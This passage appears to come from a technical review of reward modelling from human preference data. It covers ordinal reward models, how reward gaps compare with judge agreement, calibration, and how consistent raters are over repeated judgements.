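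The results support this. Adjusting β, rather than keeping it constant, improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds it identified less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where the judge had systematically picked the wrong answer. The method may be useful where a judge recognises errors better than the raters do. Where people disagree about what counts as an error, it would let the judge overrule them, which Horter and colleagues acknowledge as a risk of paternalism.

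### Rewards as ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single reward with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The probability that people prefer a to b is the chance that a rating drawn for a is higher than one drawn for b. This is close to Thurstone's model, but the impressions can follow any distribution, including one with two peaks for a response that divides opinion. In the continuous version, a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape gives the Bradley–Terry model, as Yellott's result suggests.

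Unanimous choices can't produce infinite rewards here, because training can't push a response's rating past the end of the scale. But the choices give less information about how far apart two responses are. If a is certain to get a 7 and b a 6, the model predicts that a will be chosen 100% of the time, just as it would if a were certain to get a 10 and b a 1. A developer who averaged the ratings to obtain a reward would face Stevens's objection to averaging an ordinal scale.

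One method anchors the scale with extra labels that mark responses as good, normal or bad. These labels give information about absolute quality that comparisons lack, but they don't establish that the step from bad to normal is as large as the step from normal to good. The method picked the better response 2.9% to 7.4% more accurately than earlier reward models, but this accuracy measures only whether it put two responses in the right order.

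### Checking learned gaps against repeated labels

To test the sizes of reward gaps, researchers need several labels for the same pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on each of two datasets, MultiPref, which has four judges per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They then examined the models' predictions for 500 new pairs. If the learned gaps tracked choice frequencies, they would be large where the judges agreed and close to zero where the judges split.

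The reward models didn't separate pairs the judges agreed on from pairs they disagreed on very well. One model, which Zhang and colleagues trained to predict HelpSteer2's ratings from 1 to 5, put the responses 1.57 points apart on average when the judges agreed on a winner and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. When the judges disagreed most sharply, the gap was 1.34 points, larger than for disagreements in general.

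Part of the problem is that developers often keep only the majority choice. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majorities gave its favoured response an average 79% chance of winning in pairs where the judges agreed. Training on every individual label lowered this to 67%, even though none of the judges in those pairs had rejected the majority's choice. Individual labels lowered the model's confidence about pairs in general, including those where high confidence was justified. Zhang and colleagues used a model that predicts a distribution of rewards, which raised the chance of correctly telling a divided pair from an agreed one by 16 percentage points.

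Researchers also check whether reward models are calibrated. If a model is calibrated, then among all the pairs where it gives one response an 80% chance of winning, that response wins 80% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that better-calibrated reward models also tended to be more accurate on RewardBench 2, though not always. The paper compared the models' predictions with the benchmark's answers, so its test doesn't show whether the predictions match how often people choose each response. Calibration is also measured on average, so a calibrated model can be wrong about individual pairs. If people choose the better response 60% of the time in half the pairs and 100% of the time in the rest, a model that predicts 80% for every pair is perfectly calibrated but wrong about how strong the preference is in each one.

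A reward model that exactly matched how often judges agree might still misestimate how strongly each of them feels. In *WorldJen* (2026), a test of video generators, seven people compared pairs of videos, and one of them judged all 750 pairs twice. That person made the same choice both times in 89.7% of pairs, while different people agreed on only 66.9%. If each choice were independent and the favoured video were chosen equally often in every pair, that person would choose it 94.6% of the time and the group 79.1%. The log-odds are 2.85 and 1.33, so a reward model fitted to the group would give a gap less than half the size of the one implied by that person's choices. Memory of earlier answers may account for some of the difference.
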